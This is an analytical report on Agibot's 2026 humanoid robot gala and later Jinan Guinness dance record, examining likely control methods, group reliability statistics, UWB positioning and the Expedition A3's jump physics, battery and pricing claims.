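Once the policy runs on the robot, the robot's independence depends on what data the policy receives. The BeyondMimic tracking policy received the joints' angles and speeds, the body's own motion, its deviation from the reference, the previous command and the current point in the recording, but no camera images or sound. A robot with such a policy can recover from a push but cannot see that its dance partner has stopped. Nikita Rudin, the head of the robotics company Flexion, argued in TWIML AI's *Intelligent Robots in 2026* (2026) that images add noise and make the transfer from simulation considerably more complicated. He also considered robot locomotion far from solved, even without images.

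### How reliable such robots had become

Laboratories had shown most of the relevant movements on real robots before Agibot Night. *KungfuBot*'s project page lists a jump kick, a roundhouse kick, a 360-degree spin and Tai Chi, all on a G1. Xie's group achieved this partly by reducing the error the reward tolerated as the policy improved. They reported much lower tracking errors than earlier methods.

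Liao and colleagues picked 25 of the 40 long recordings in a standard collection, and their policies completed all 25 in simulation. Their test space was too small for the full recordings, so they ran 29 difficult excerpts on the real G1. The robot did two cartwheels in a row, jumped with a full turn, and danced the Charleston. It also repeated a side kick and a footballer's goal celebration five times in succession without getting worse. It occasionally failed when it lost track of its own position, particularly while getting up from the ground.

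The most useful figures come from Wang and colleagues, who counted an attempt as successful if the G1 finished the motion without human help or a safety shutdown. They first trained a separate expert policy for each motion, then taught a single policy to imitate all the experts. Finally, they trained a small additional policy that corrected the commands to keep them within the limits of real motors.

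| Type of movement | Motions | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips | 7 | 55 | 53 |
| Handsprings | 5 | 35 | 31 |
| Other acrobatics | 4 | 15 | 12 |
| Breakdancing | 5 | 22 | 19 |
| Martial arts | 3 | 30 | 28 |
| All | 24 | 157 | 143 (91%) |

Agibot's release counted flips among the gala's high-difficulty movements, but they were the most reliable category. They became stable once the training included realistic motor limits. Breakdancing, in which hands and feet keep changing their contact with the floor, also needed the more aggressive variation in simulated physics. During hard acrobatic landings, the motors braked so sharply that the robot's electrical protection could cut in, and the researchers had to penalize hard braking at the knees before the robot performed these moves stably.

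Several of the researchers work for Unitree, including its founder, Wang Xingxing, so they had an interest in good results, but they reported failures in every category. The institute behind most of the work unveiled it on 6 March 2026, according to Beijing Daily's *Capable of Thomas Flares and Dozens of 'Dynamic Movements'* (2026), a month after Agibot Night. The work is evidence of what a rival's robot could do that winter, but not of what Agibot used.

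A stage show should be able to beat these rates, because its engineers can train one policy for one routine on a floor they know and drop any move that keeps failing. A group routine would also need a higher rate. If each of 24 robots finished a routine as often as the G1 finished its martial arts moves (28 times out of 30), and failures were independent, all 24 would succeed together only about one time in five. Either Agibot's group routines were easier than the moves in these trials, its robots were more dependable, or viewers did not see every failure.

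### LinkCraft

In October 2025, less than four months before the gala, Agibot launched LinkCraft, a platform for turning human movement into robot movement, intended for people who cannot program (Agibot, 2025). A user uploads a video of a person moving. Software extracts the movement, retargets it and sends it through what Agibot calls a "cloud-powered imitation learning framework", which produces a control strategy for the robot. The research groups used the same stages, but LinkCraft's customers do not see the laboratory work. The company named dance and martial arts among the intended uses.

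At the China International Import Expo in 2025, visitors filmed a short gesture on a phone, such as a wave or a heart sign, and an X2 copied it. Agibot reported that one visitor taught the robot a new gesture within minutes. We can't infer from this how long LinkCraft needs for a flip, because a wave barely disturbs a robot's balance. The software may have moved only the arms while an existing policy kept the robot upright, or it may have used a general policy that Agibot had trained beforehand.

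LinkCraft also offers voice imitation and group control, according to the X2 listing from Bett, an education technology fair, which also lists more than 20 movements that the robot already supports. With those functions, a producer could put together much of a variety number without writing code. Agibot plausibly used LinkCraft, or the tools behind it, for the gala, but the release on the show does not mention it. A professional production may well have relied on motion capture and hand-tuned policies instead.

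In April 2026, two months after the show, Agibot (2026) announced two more models. BFM imitates a movement from a single demonstration or short video. GCFM turns text, audio or video into motion in real time, which Agibot says allows "dynamic improvisation". A robot that improvised to music would choose its actions in a way that a robot following a tracking policy does not. Agibot did not connect either model with the gala.

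### Act by act

The middle column below is entirely inference. The right-hand column lists everything Agibot disclosed in its release about how the robots moved in each act. The release includes no method of control for any of the acts.

| Act | Likeliest control | What Agibot disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Group dances and martial arts | Motion tracking | Precise timing, consistent motion |
| Flips and rapid turns | Motion tracking | Fluidity and balance |
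| Flight on wires | Replay or motion tracking | Nothing |
| Runway walk | Trained walking policy on a set path, perhaps with an operator steering | Fluidity and balance |
| Comedy | Scripted speech and gestures, perhaps with an operator giving cues | "Increasingly natural timing", coordination of roles |
| Lip-synced songs | Stored gestures timed to the recording | Nothing |
| Floating illusion | Replay, with a balance policy for any robot that stood on legs | Robots alone performed it |
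| Card magic | Stored routine, possibly with teleoperation | Robots and magicians performed it jointly |
| Dancing with people | Stored routine that the people matched | "Real-time alignment" |

For the group dances and the flips, the other three methods are easy to rule out. With replay, the robots could not react to even the smallest slip. Teleoperation would require an operator to perform the flip, or two dozen operators to move in unison, while a stored routine gives the same result more easily. Software that chose its own steps would have no advantage in a choreographed number and could ruin the formation.

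Robots that sang or lay still had less to do. The songs were recordings, so a technician could fit the gestures to the soundtrack beforehand. Replaying preset movements might also have been enough for the robot on wires. Offstage, the team that worked from AI-generated videos kept its G1 attached to an overhead frame as a precaution.

Teleoperation seems most plausible in the card magic act. A stored movement would be enough for a robot to hold out a card or point to one. Picking one card from a pack held by a moving person is much harder, and needs either a program that detects the card or an operator who can see it. The accounts of the trick do not specify whether a program or an operator handled the cards.

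The phrase "real-time alignment" suggests that the robots followed the human dancers in the group routines. A simple test would be to have a dancer stop halfway through and see whether the robots stop too or carry on with a stored routine.

The waltz is harder to judge, because partners push and pull each other. A policy trained with random shoves and soft joints would give way a little under a partner's hand and then recover. An audience might mistake that for following, even if the robot had no program for following a partner.

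Some specialists doubt that agile robots are built for human company. *Stop Pretending Social Robots Are Inevitable* (2026), by researchers in human–robot interaction, praises the motors and control of machines that do fast martial arts, but says none of them appear to have features specifically for interacting with people. That fits the tracking policies described above, which do not respond to people nearby, but it is too broad for Agibot's range. The company sells the X2 with conversational ability, and it reported that an A2 at the import expo greeted bank customers, asked what they needed and carried drinks around the crowd. If this account is accurate, the A2 could choose some of its own actions in a setting prepared for it.

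Agibot's gala release mentions the A2's "autonomous navigation" in a passage about what each product line can do for customers, not about what the robot did on stage. heise wrote that the G2 robots were able to show off their "interactive AI", which closely resembles the wording of the same passage. An A2 needs only to speak prepared lines at the right moment to introduce an act, and that would also be safer for a broadcast with a fixed running order.

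### The claim of emotional intelligence

Xinhua said the robots in the comedy talk show displayed "nascent emotional intelligence," the strongest claim anyone made about their independence. For this to be true, the robots would have had to detect something about the other performers or the audience and choose to respond with embarrassment or confusion because it suited the situation.

The alternative is a script with animated gestures. An operator can wait for the laughter to die down and then press a button to trigger the next gesture, so the timing can adapt to the audience without any intelligence in the robot.

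A scripted robot makes the same gesture at the same point in every performance, apart from an operator's adjustments, while a robot that understood the scene would react differently when a joke failed or another performer missed a line. Xinhua reported no such incident, and the audience's laughter doesn't show whether the robots understood the scene, since people also laugh at puppets and cartoons.

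A product Agibot was selling at the time also suggests that the performance was scripted. In November 2025 the company launched LinkSoul, which lets users create a robot's character through a visual interface, give it a voice, personality, behaviours and memory, and arrange what it does (Pandaily, *AgiBot Launches “LinkSoul,” a Zero-Code Platform for Building a Robot’s Personality*, 2025). A robot's shy or muddled manner can therefore be something a person chose.

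Agibot's April 2026 announcement included WITA Omni, a model that sounds closer to Xinhua's description. It combines vision, sound, language and action, and Agibot says it gives "emotionally intelligent responses" with matching speech, gestures and expressions. An early version could have been running in February, but Agibot would have had every reason to say so after showing it to more than a million people. The company's release on the night did not mention emotional intelligence. It claimed natural timing, coordination of roles and expressive behaviour, all of which are compatible with a script.

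Xinhua's article also describes the setting inconsistently, calling the gala "meticulously staged" and, a few paragraphs later, a stress test for robots in "complex, unpredictable environments". Meticulous staging removes most of the unpredictability that would have tested the robots' understanding. It is much more likely that their reactions were scripted. If theatres stage the programme regularly, as Agibot hopes, anyone could check by attending twice and comparing the robots' reactions.

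### Tesla's bartenders

Reuters compared Agibot's show with a 2024 event where Tesla's Optimus robots tended bar. Unlike a stage routine, bartending can't be fully recorded beforehand, because guests arrive in no particular order and want different things, and the robots have to handle cups without spilling them. The robots needed either software that could respond to each guest or people who could, and Tesla had people direct them.

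"Human-directed" could mean anything from an operator controlling every finger to one picking the next task from a menu. Either way, a policy running on the robot may have kept it balanced. The operators were needed for the part of the job that varied from guest to guest.

Agibot's programme contained little of that kind of work. If nobody steered its robots during the show, they were more independent than Tesla's in that respect. They were no better at deciding what to do, because a choreographer had made the decisions earlier. A robot repeating those decisions could not have served a drink to a guest who changed the order.

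Hidden direction is also more misleading at a bar than in a sketch. A guest who orders a drink and gets it will naturally think the robot understood the request, whereas most people assume that a comedian has rehearsed. At Agibot Night, viewers were most likely to make a similar mistake during the talk show and the dances with people, where phrases such as "emotional intelligence" and "real-time alignment" encouraged them to credit the robots with perception when the performances were probably rehearsed.

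## What it takes to keep many robots in step

A trained control policy can keep one robot upright through a dance, but it has no information about the robots on either side. A troupe also needs a shared clock, a known position for each robot, and a plan for when one of them fails. Agibot's release on the gala covers none of this, but the company disclosed more in October 2026, when 110 of its Expedition A3 robots set a Guinness record by dancing together in Jinan. It credited LinkBots, its software for coordinating many robots, and ultra-wideband (UWB) positioning, which locates a robot by timing short radio pulses between it and fixed beacons.

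### A shared clock

To start a group of robots together, it is usually better to send them the routine in advance and have each one begin at an agreed time on its own clock. If a computer instead sent each robot a radio signal at the moment it should move, some messages would arrive late, or get lost and need repeating, so some robots would start after the others.

The robots' clocks then have to show the same time. An ordinary quartz clock can gain or lose about 20 microseconds every second. Two clocks that drift in opposite directions at that rate would be 14 milliseconds apart at the end of the Jinan dance, which lasted 5 minutes and 43 seconds, and 144 milliseconds apart after an hour. Robots therefore have to correct their clocks during a long show.

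A late robot is also in the wrong place. At 1 metre per second, a delay of 100 milliseconds leaves it 10 centimetres behind, and a hand swinging at 3 metres per second trails its neighbours' hands by 30 centimetres. According to 浦东观察's *110台人形机器人同台起舞，智元远征A3创吉尼斯世界纪录* (2026), which drew on company statements, the A3s shared one time base and kept in step to within milliseconds. An error of 5 milliseconds would shift a robot walking at 1 metre per second by only half a centimetre. If the company's claim is right, position was a bigger problem than timing in Jinan.

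Robots that move in time with each other can still strike different poses, because each joint measures its angle from a zero point that may be slightly off. If a shoulder's zero point is off by 2 degrees, a hand 70 centimetres away is off by about 2.4 centimetres, even if the command is correct. Wang Chuang, a senior vice-president of Agibot, said the production line had given all the A3s the same joint zero points, torque settings and library of movements. His mention of a library suggests that these robots performed prepared movements, as the gala's dancers probably did.

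### Finding each robot on the floor

A robot can estimate where it is from its own steps, but the errors add up. If it turns 5 degrees too little and then walks 3 metres, it ends up 26 centimetres from its mark. Such errors hardly matter when robots dance on the spot, but a troupe that changes formation needs each robot's position to be measured from outside the robot.

UWB does this by timing radio waves, which cover about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second). In one common scheme:

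1. The robot sends a pulse to a beacon at a known position.
2. The beacon replies after a fixed delay, say 200,000 nanoseconds.
3. The robot receives the reply 200,040 nanoseconds after sending its own pulse.
4. The signals therefore spent 40 nanoseconds in the air, or 20 each way, so the beacon is about 6 metres away.

As a formula:

distance = speed of light × (total time − reply delay) / 2

A signal that covers a very wide band of frequencies can form a very short pulse, whose arrival the receiver can time more exactly. Keeping the distance error below 10 centimetres requires a one-way time accurate to about a third of a nanosecond. If the clock rates of the robot and the beacon differ by 20 parts in a million, the wait of 200,000 nanoseconds adds an error of 4 nanoseconds to the total, which shifts the distance by 60 centimetres. Exchanging a third message can cancel most of that error.

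One distance places the robot somewhere on a circle around the beacon. A second beacon narrows this to the two points where the circles cross, and a third shows which is correct. With a hundred robots, these exchanges take up a lot of radio time, so some systems have synchronized beacons transmit while the robots only listen. Each robot then works out its position from the differences in the signals' arrival times. 浦东观察 does not specify which method Agibot uses.

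A robot or person in the way can block the direct pulse, so the receiver times a reflection from a wall instead. The reflection has travelled further, which makes the beacon seem more distant than it is. 浦东观察 lists this kind of blocking among the conditions in Jinan, along with sunlight, and reports that the robots' coordinates did not drift. Sunlight has little effect on radio but can dazzle cameras and depth sensors. Agibot calls its system "fusion" positioning. This normally means that software combines the radio readings with data from other sensors, such as those that measure the robot's own motion, so one bad reading does less harm.

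Agibot describes the positioning accuracy as "centimeter-level", but its product page for the A3 lists an error of up to 10 centimetres in either direction for a single robot. If two neighbours were each 10 centimetres too close to the other, the gap between them would shrink by 20 centimetres. If they were also each walking towards the other at 1 metre per second and both stopped 100 milliseconds late, it would shrink by another 20. A choreographer has to leave room for these errors as well as for swinging arms.

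Wang said that LinkBots calculates the paths between formations from each robot's actual state instead of replaying recorded paths, according to Le Fil Robotique's *AgiBot synchronise 110 humanoïdes Expedition A3 pour un record Guinness* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a Pandaily article. If a robot drifted half a step to the left, it would get a new route to its next mark, whereas a replayed route would carry the error along. Wang was describing routes across the floor, so the jumps and arm movements could still be fixed routines.

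### When one robot drops out

If a robot falls or loses its connection, the simplest response is to leave a gap, which works as long as the other robots don't have to cross that spot. If they do, the software must steer them around it. Stopping the whole group is the last resort, and it takes care with legged robots, because a standing robot falls over if its motors switch off.

Unitree's group-control software, UniUni, is a useful comparison because its workings are easier to follow. Unitree released it on 16 October 2026, free for owners of its H2 and G1 humanoids. According to DoNews' *宇树UniUni免费开放*, one computer runs the group. The user arranges movements along a timeline, much as in video editing, and draws routes on a map. In one example, the software generates the routes and movements for six robots dancing the *yangge* in two rows, and the user then adjusts their length and the transitions.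 The system synchronizes positions and tasks before the start, monitors the robots as they perform, and includes an emergency stop. DoNews considers getting the remaining robots to take over the work of one that drops out an unsolved problem.

Lightning News' *上百台人形机器人同时跳舞，刷新吉尼斯世界纪录！* (2026) reports that Agibot's LinkBots system also compensates for faults, so that one robot going offline does not disturb the formation, and that two 5G modules make the radio link more dependable. Holding a formation is easier than taking over a missing dancer's part. A robot with its routine in memory can carry on for a while without a connection. Agibot's dance in Jinan reportedly had no errors. If so, no robot dropped out and the performance did not test the fault compensation.

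A central computer also brings a risk. At the World Robot Conference in Beijing, Yu Huan, co-founder of a Hangzhou drone company, said that when one system directs every drone, the communication load grows with the number of drones and a fault at the centre can affect them all (Chen Yante, 2026, *2026世界机器人大会*). Yu proposed that each drone instead observe its surroundings and exchange information only with those nearby. Lü Feng, who runs a logistics robot company, warned at the same conference that a hundred robots may not work smoothly together even if ten do. For example, two robots that meet in a narrow aisle may both give way, then both move forward again, and neither gets through.

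On stage, a choreographer can prevent such a standoff by deciding beforehand which robot goes first. Central planning therefore suits a dance better than a warehouse where the orders change all day. It is unclear how LinkBots divides the work between the central computer and the robots. Le Fil Robotique mentions distributed decision-making, while Yangtse Evening Post's *百台机器人齐舞，挑战吉尼斯！* (2026) describes one person with one computer directing the whole group.

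### Why large groups need very reliable robots

If each robot finishes a routine with probability p, independently of the others, all n robots finish with probability pⁿ.

| Chance that one robot finishes | All 24 finish | All 110 finish |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 48% | 4% |
| 99% | 79% | 33% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |
| 99.95% | 99% | 95% |

A robot that fails once in a hundred performances would be good enough for a solo act. But if 110 robots each failed that often, at least one would fail in two shows out of three. For a 95% chance of a clean performance by 110 robots, each robot can fail only about once in 2,000 performances.

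A good plan for failures greatly relaxes this requirement. With p at 99%, the chance that no more than two of the 110 robots drop out is 90%. A producer who can hide two gaps in the formation therefore gains almost as much as one who makes every robot ten times more reliable.

The formula does not hold when failures have a common cause. All the robots may depend on the same radio network, beacons and software. If a shared radio fault ruins 2% of shows, no improvement to the individual robots can raise the success rate above 98%. Robots of one model also have the same weaknesses, so a slippery floor that brings down one may bring down several. A falling robot can also knock over its neighbour.

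Shared causes of failure can also make a clean show more likely than the formula suggests. In an extreme case, all the robots would fail together in 1% of shows and none would fail in the rest. The group would then perform cleanly 99% of the time, not 33%. An observer who saw one clean show couldn't tell whether the robots were like this or were individually very reliable.

### The Guinness record in Jinan

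The 110 A3s danced on 24 October 2026 at the Yellow River International Convention and Exhibition Center. They changed places and formations, jumped, flipped, moved in waves and formed the digits of a countdown. LinkBots could send separate instructions to subgroups, so that one part of the formation could move differently from the rest. A Guinness adjudicator at the event confirmed the total of 110. The technology site IT之家 reported in *智元在山东济南组织110台人形机器人同时跳舞，创下吉尼斯世界纪录* (2026) that the robots made no errors.

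Xinhua's *110 humanoid robots set dance world record* (2026) reported that no one controlled the robots in real time during the dance. This is consistent with the account that one person ran the dance from one computer, if that person started and monitored it but did not steer the robots.

Wang said that all 110 were production models, not specially tuned demonstration machines. They had arrived folded up in crates, and 浦东观察 reports that they could leave the crates and take up their starting positions by themselves. This could lower the cost of a touring show, since setting out 110 robots by hand, at five minutes each, would take more than nine hours of work.

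The number was not unusual for dancing robots. Guinness World Records' *Most robots dancing simultaneously* credits the Italian telecommunications company TIM with 1,372 in Rome in 2018, so Agibot's title for humanoids is separate. The distinction must involve more than a humanlike shape, because Swatman, in *Watch more than 1,300 robots dance simultaneously to break a world record*, also called the Rome robots humanoids, though they were just under 40 centimetres tall.

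The records of 2016 and 2017 are more useful for comparison, because press reports also gave the number of robots that started.

| Record | Robot | Height | Started | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qingdao, 2016 | QRC-2 | 43.8 cm | 1,040 | 1,007 |
| Guangzhou, 2017 | Dobi | Knee-high | 1,100 | 1,069 |
| Jinan, 2026 | Expedition A3 | 173 cm | 110, if none failed | 110 |

In Qingdao, each robot had to dance for a full minute to count toward the record, according to Swatman's *1,007 dancing robots break world record in China*. One mobile phone controlled them all, and the manufacturer, Ever Win, had added encryption to reduce interference from nearby phones and Bluetooth devices. Based on the starting number in Quartz's *Dancing robots have broken a Guinness World Record*, 96.8% of the robots finished. The others fell over or failed to dance.

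A year later, 97.2% of the Dobi robots finished. Guinness World Records deducted those that fell. IBTimes UK's *Watch 1,069 dancing robots set a new Guinness World Record* described some that fell over and continued the routine on their backs. Those robots were clearly not adjusting to their situation. The Dobis waved their arms, tapped their feet and flashed their eyes in places that people had arranged, so they did not need to detect their own positions.

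By 2026 the robots were about four times as tall as those in Qingdao and weighed 55 kilograms each. They had to balance through jumps and flips and cross the floor without running into each other, and a fall could do more damage. Their dance lasted 5 minutes and 43 seconds, nearly six times as long as the minute in Qingdao, which gave faults more time to occur. If the Qingdao robots had failed at a steady rate, about 17% of them would have dropped out in that time. The true figure would probably be lower, because some of them never started dancing. Jinan was easier only in that its group was about a tenth the size of the earlier ones.

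At the 2017 success rate, all 110 robots would finish in only about 4% of performances. The clean run in Jinan is therefore fairly good evidence that the A3s were more reliable than the Dobis, and on a harder task. It is much weaker evidence that they were reliable enough to tour. Even if each A3 failed in 2.7% of performances, all 110 would finish about once in twenty attempts. Showing with 95% confidence that each robot fails no more than once in 2,000 performances would take about 55 consecutive clean runs.

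The chance of a clean run also depends on the number of attempts. If each of the 110 robots had a 99% chance of finishing, Agibot would have had a 33% chance of a clean run with one attempt and a 70% chance of at least one with three. Le Fil Robotique noted that there was no data on falls, rehearsals or fault tolerance, and wrote that Agibot had probably installed the positioning equipment in the hall beforehand. It saw the event mainly as proof that the company could build robots in series and deploy them. That seems a little harsh, since a company could build 110 robots and still be unable to make them change formation together.

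Agibot's rivals were working on the same problem. In August 2026, 80 Booster Robotics robots lined up and changed formation by themselves, according to CCTV.com's *机器人走个方阵，有什么难的？* (2026).

### What the gala showed about reliability

The opening dance at Agibot Night used 24 robots on the floor and one on wires, about an eighth of the advertised total. It is the only act with a robot count exact enough for a calculation.

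Without a count of falls from Agibot, it is unclear whether every robot stayed on its feet. Even if all 24 dancers finished on the first attempt, robots with a failure rate of nearly 12% each would do the same about once in twenty tries. A clean opening dance would therefore show little more than that the robots were not very unreliable. Counting the other acts would strengthen the evidence, but only for the robots that did something difficult. Even 200 clean performances would be consistent with a failure rate of 1.5%.

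Evidence from other events helps a little. According to Guinness World Records' *Longest journey walked by a humanoid robot*, an Agibot A2 walked 106.286 kilometres between 10 and 13 November 2025, three months before the gala. Engineers had spent April and May that year improving the model to keep it from falling during hundreds of hours of continuous operation. This shows that Agibot was working seriously on endurance. But one walking robot set the record, and the opening dance used two dozen robots of another model. The Jinan dance makes it more believable that Agibot could coordinate 24 robots in February, although it came eight months later and also used a different model. It is not known whether LinkBots or UWB had any part in the gala.

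Agibot could settle much of this with figures that it probably has:

- how many robots started each act and how many finished it
- how often the robots rehearsed, and how many fell or needed help in the last rehearsals
- how many spare robots stood ready, and how many of them went on stage
- whether the broadcast showed a first attempt

The rehearsals would be the most informative because they include many more performances than the show. If 24 robots had rehearsed the opening dance 20 times with two falls in all, each robot's failure rate would be about 0.4% per dance, and the troupe could expect to finish without a fall nine times out of ten. A spare could replace a robot that failed its checks before the show, but not one that fell mid-dance.

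A tour would produce the same kind of data in public. Thirteen clean performances in a row by 24 robots would show, with 95% confidence, that each robot fails less than once in a hundred dances.

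## The Expedition A3 and its kung fu

The Expedition A3 was not among the robots that Agibot listed for the gala. The company presented it five days later, in a video dated 13 February 2026. The A3's kicks in that video are evidence of what Agibot could build that winter, but not of what its robots did at the gala. The video and the gala are easy to confuse because Agibot released a lot of robot kung fu that week. Mugglehead's *Viral clip shows AgiBot humanoids practicing kung fu form with Shaolin monks* describes another clip, from 7 February, in which half-size X2 robots punch and kick in time with monks at the Shaolin Temple in Henan province. The A3 is a newer, full-size machine.

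### The video

The video, titled "Peerless Master", was set in a practice room with New Year decorations. GMT8 Press' *Zhiyuan Robot officially announces the release of the new generation full-size humanoid* (2026) lists flying kicks, consecutive flying kicks, "air strolls" and spinning kicks on the ground. According to Militarnyi's *Humanoid Robot Expedition A3 AGIBOT Trained to Perform Kung Fu Techniques*, the robot also hit several objects one after another in midair.

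The "air strolls", which Agibot's product page calls "aerial walking", are steps that the robot takes in mid-jump. They don't change the path of its centre of mass, which is fixed at take-off. They are still hard to perform, because the legs have to finish them in time to put a foot in the right place for landing.

The announcement carried by GMT8 Press does not give the number of attempts or mention cuts, safety cables or falls. If a flying kick worked only one time in three, ten attempts would still have a 98% chance of producing at least one clean kick. The footage therefore supports the claim that the A3 can do these moves, but shows almost nothing about how often it succeeds.

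A viewer can at least estimate the height of a jump from the time the robot spends in the air:

height = 9.81 × time² / 8

At 30 frames a second, a jump with 17 frames in the air lasts 0.57 seconds, which corresponds to a height of about 40 centimetres. This estimate holds only if the footage runs at its true speed. If an editor slowed it by a fifth, the same jump would seem to last 0.71 seconds and reach about 62 centimetres.

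### What a jump demands of the robot

Agibot's product page, datasheet and manuals list no jump height for the A3, so 40 centimetres will serve as an example. To raise its centre of mass that far, the robot has to leave the floor at

speed = √(2 × 9.81 × 0.4) = 2.8 metres per second

and, if it lands in the posture in which it took off, it is in the air for

time = 2 × 2.8 / 9.81 = 0.57 seconds.

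To kick twice in one jump, the robot has less than 0.3 seconds for each kick. Jumping higher adds little time, since the robot would have to jump four times as high to double its time in the air. Consecutive kicks therefore depend at least as much on leg speed as on jump height.

The robot has to gain its speed during the push-off. If it rises 0.3 metres out of a crouch while pushing with a steady force, its average speed is 1.4 metres per second and the push lasts 0.21 seconds. The legs do the work of lifting 55 kilograms through the push-off and the flight:

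work = 55 × 9.81 × (0.3 + 0.4) = 378 joules

average power = 378 / 0.21 = 1.8 kilowatts

Power is force times speed, so it rises during the push and reaches about 3.5 kilowatts at take-off. Agibot states a peak of 12 kilowatts, but this is probably the electrical power going into the robot. The Agibot A3 datasheet from RBTX, an online robot marketplace, gives the peak "at 150 A", which implies an 80-volt supply. The motors turn part of the input power into heat, and the arms and the kicking leg use some of the rest.

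The work grows in proportion to the robot's weight, which explains Agibot's effort to make the robot lighter. CnTechPost's *Agibot reveals technical details of new humanoid robot ahead of official launch* reports that Agibot replaced the usual aluminium with magnesium alloy and used titanium alloy at the points of greatest stress. Magnesium is about a third lighter than aluminium for the same volume but generally weaker. Titanium is heavier and much stronger, so it makes sense to use it only where a part might break. The robot also has parts made of TPU, a rubbery plastic.

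The A3 is light for its height compared with Unitree's G1, which is about 132 centimetres tall and weighs about 35 kilograms, according to Dezeen's *Unitree G1 Robot by Unitree*. A G1 enlarged to the A3's 173 centimetres, with the same proportions and materials, would weigh 35 × (173/132)³, or about 79 kilograms, and the example jump would take 43% more work than it does for the A3.

Torque sets a tighter limit than power does. The datasheet gives a peak joint torque of 320 newton-metres, which the Agibot A3 entry in the robot directory Humanoid.Guide attributes to the knee. In the example, the legs push with 2.3 times the robot's weight, or about 1,260 newtons. If the thigh and shin are each 40 centimetres long, a crouch of 30 centimetres puts the knee about 31 centimetres from the line along which the leg pushes. Each knee then needs about 200 newton-metres at the bottom of the crouch,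 comfortably within the limit. A robot that took off from one leg, as people often do for a flying kick, would need nearly 400 newton-metres from that knee, which exceeds the limit. It would have to start from a shallower bend, jump lower or gain some speed from a run-up.

The A3 lands at the same 2.8 metres per second. If its knees give by only 10 centimetres, the average force from the floor is five times the robot's weight, but if they give by 30 centimetres, it is 2.3 times. The joints can yield because, according to the directory, they have low-ratio gears. A motor usually turns many times for each turn of the joint, and the rotor's resistance to sudden movement, as felt at the joint, grows with the square of the gear ratio. A ratio of 10 multiplies it by 100, and a ratio of 100 multiplies it by 10,000. With a high ratio, a hard landing loads the gear teeth before the motor can start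 to turn. But with a low ratio, the motor must produce more of the torque itself, so it has to be strong and draw a large current.

Of the 31 degrees of freedom, each leg has six, each arm seven, the waist three and the neck two. The robot jumps with its legs, but its waist and arms matter for kicks in the air. A robot in flight has nothing to push against, so when one part turns one way, the rest must turn the other way. If a kicking leg has a quarter of the rotational inertia of the rest of the body, swinging it through 90 degrees twists the body back by 22.5 degrees. The robot can offset some of this twist by moving its arms and waist, so that its feet still point the right way on landing. On the ground it can brace a foot against the floor instead, so a spinning kick there depends on friction and balance.

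### The supercar and the ten-hour battery

Agibot advertises a ratio of 0.218 kilowatts per kilogram, which is 12 kilowatts divided by 55 kilograms. On its product page, Agibot calls this "comparable to million-dollar supercars". CnTechPost repeats the comparison but calls the ratio "thrust-to-weight", which is a different quantity, used for rockets and jet aircraft.

The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is generous. A 1.5-tonne car with the same power-to-weight ratio would have 327 kilowatts, or about 440 horsepower. That is enough for a fast sports car, but million-dollar cars often have at least twice as much power. The slogan may have been mistranslated. A million yuan is about 146,000 dollars, and the comparison is fair at that price.

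It also compares a short burst from the robot with power that a car can sustain for much longer. At 12 kilowatts, the A3's 1,152-watt-hour battery would run out in less than six minutes, even if the motors did not overheat first. Jumping needs only short bursts, since each push lasts about a fifth of a second.

Agibot's claim of up to ten hours of battery life also needs checking. Over that time, a 1,152 watt-hour battery can supply an average of 115 watts, about what one or two old-fashioned light bulbs use, to run the computers, sensors, screen and motors. The figure must describe a robot that mostly stands, talks and gestures. In its online store, Agibot qualifies the claim as "up to 10 hours in conventional scenarios" and notes that endurance depends on workload.

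Agibot's *Expedition A3 Ultra Overview*, the manual for a later model, gives a more useful figure because it states the workload. It lists eight hours from the same battery capacity if the robot spends equal time standing and walking, which is an average of 144 watts. The Ultra is heavier and has more sensors and a more powerful computer, so the A3 should last somewhat longer on the same routine. Ten hours with a fair amount of standing is therefore believable.

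Acrobatics would drain the battery faster. If half the electricity becomes heat, each 40-centimetre jump uses about 756 joules. One jump every two seconds would add 378 watts to the 115 watts, and the battery would last about two hours and twenty minutes. The true time would be shorter, because this estimate ignores the power the motors use to cushion each landing and hold the crouch before the next jump.

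This is not much of a problem for a stage show. Over one hour, the battery can supply an average of 1,152 watts, ten times the load that the ten-hour figure implies. Agibot says an operator can swap the two battery packs in ten seconds without switching the robot off. The advertised endurance matters more for all-day work, such as guiding museum visitors, than for a performance.

### From the video to a product

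Agibot was building the A3 before its formal launch. The company's 10,000th robot, completed on 28 March 2026, was an A3, according to cnyes. In mid-April, GMT8 Press' *Zhiyuan Expedition A3 has completed the first batch of customer deliveries globally* (2026) reported that the first customers had received theirs in Qidong, a city in Jiangsu province. The robots were to work as guides and performers at tourist sites and cultural and exhibition venues. On 17 April, about two months after the video, Agibot officially launched the A3 at its partner conference as a "Silicon-based Stage Star".

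Deng told the conference that second-quarter production of the Expedition series had sold out, according to CnTechPost's *Agibot unveils 5 new robot platforms, targets over $1.46 billion in revenue* (2026), but he did not say how many robots that was. The series had passed 2,000 shipments, but this total includes older models such as the A2. cnyes counts 2,126 Expedition robots by 28 March, and Agibot had built 1,742 by 8 December, so it built at most about 384 in between. Some of those were probably A2s. Customers therefore probably had hundreds of A3s at most that spring.

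Agibot does not publish a price and asks buyers to contact its sales staff. The Humanoid.Guide directory lists the robot at 45,000 dollars. American Satellite's *Agibot A3 Dual-Battery Interactive Service Humanoid Robot*, a reseller's page, lists a pre-order price of 69,995 dollars, over 50 percent more. The reseller's margin and import costs could account for much of the difference. Neither figure is a reliable guide to what a theatre or theme park would pay for dozens of robots.

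It is also unclear whether buyers get the kung fu moves. Agibot sells a Standard and a Developer version with identical hardware. The Standard version includes an "entertainment skill package", but the store does not list its moves. The store warns next to its demonstration videos that the capabilities shown are "not enabled by default" and may require programming and validation for the task. According to the datasheet, the Standard version does not allow such development at platform level. Its owners can still create movements with LinkCraft, but customers who want a particular move, such as a flying kick, may want to ask for it in the contract.

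The speeds raise the same doubt. The store advertises walking at up to 1.8 metres per second and running at up to 5, while Agibot's developer manual, *Expedition A3 Overview*, gives a maximum of 1.2. The Ultra's manual may explain the difference, as it lists everyday walking at less than 1.2 metres per second, with 1.8 as the everyday maximum and 5 as the top running speed. The advertised speeds are probably real, but an owner can expect the robot to walk slowly most of the time.

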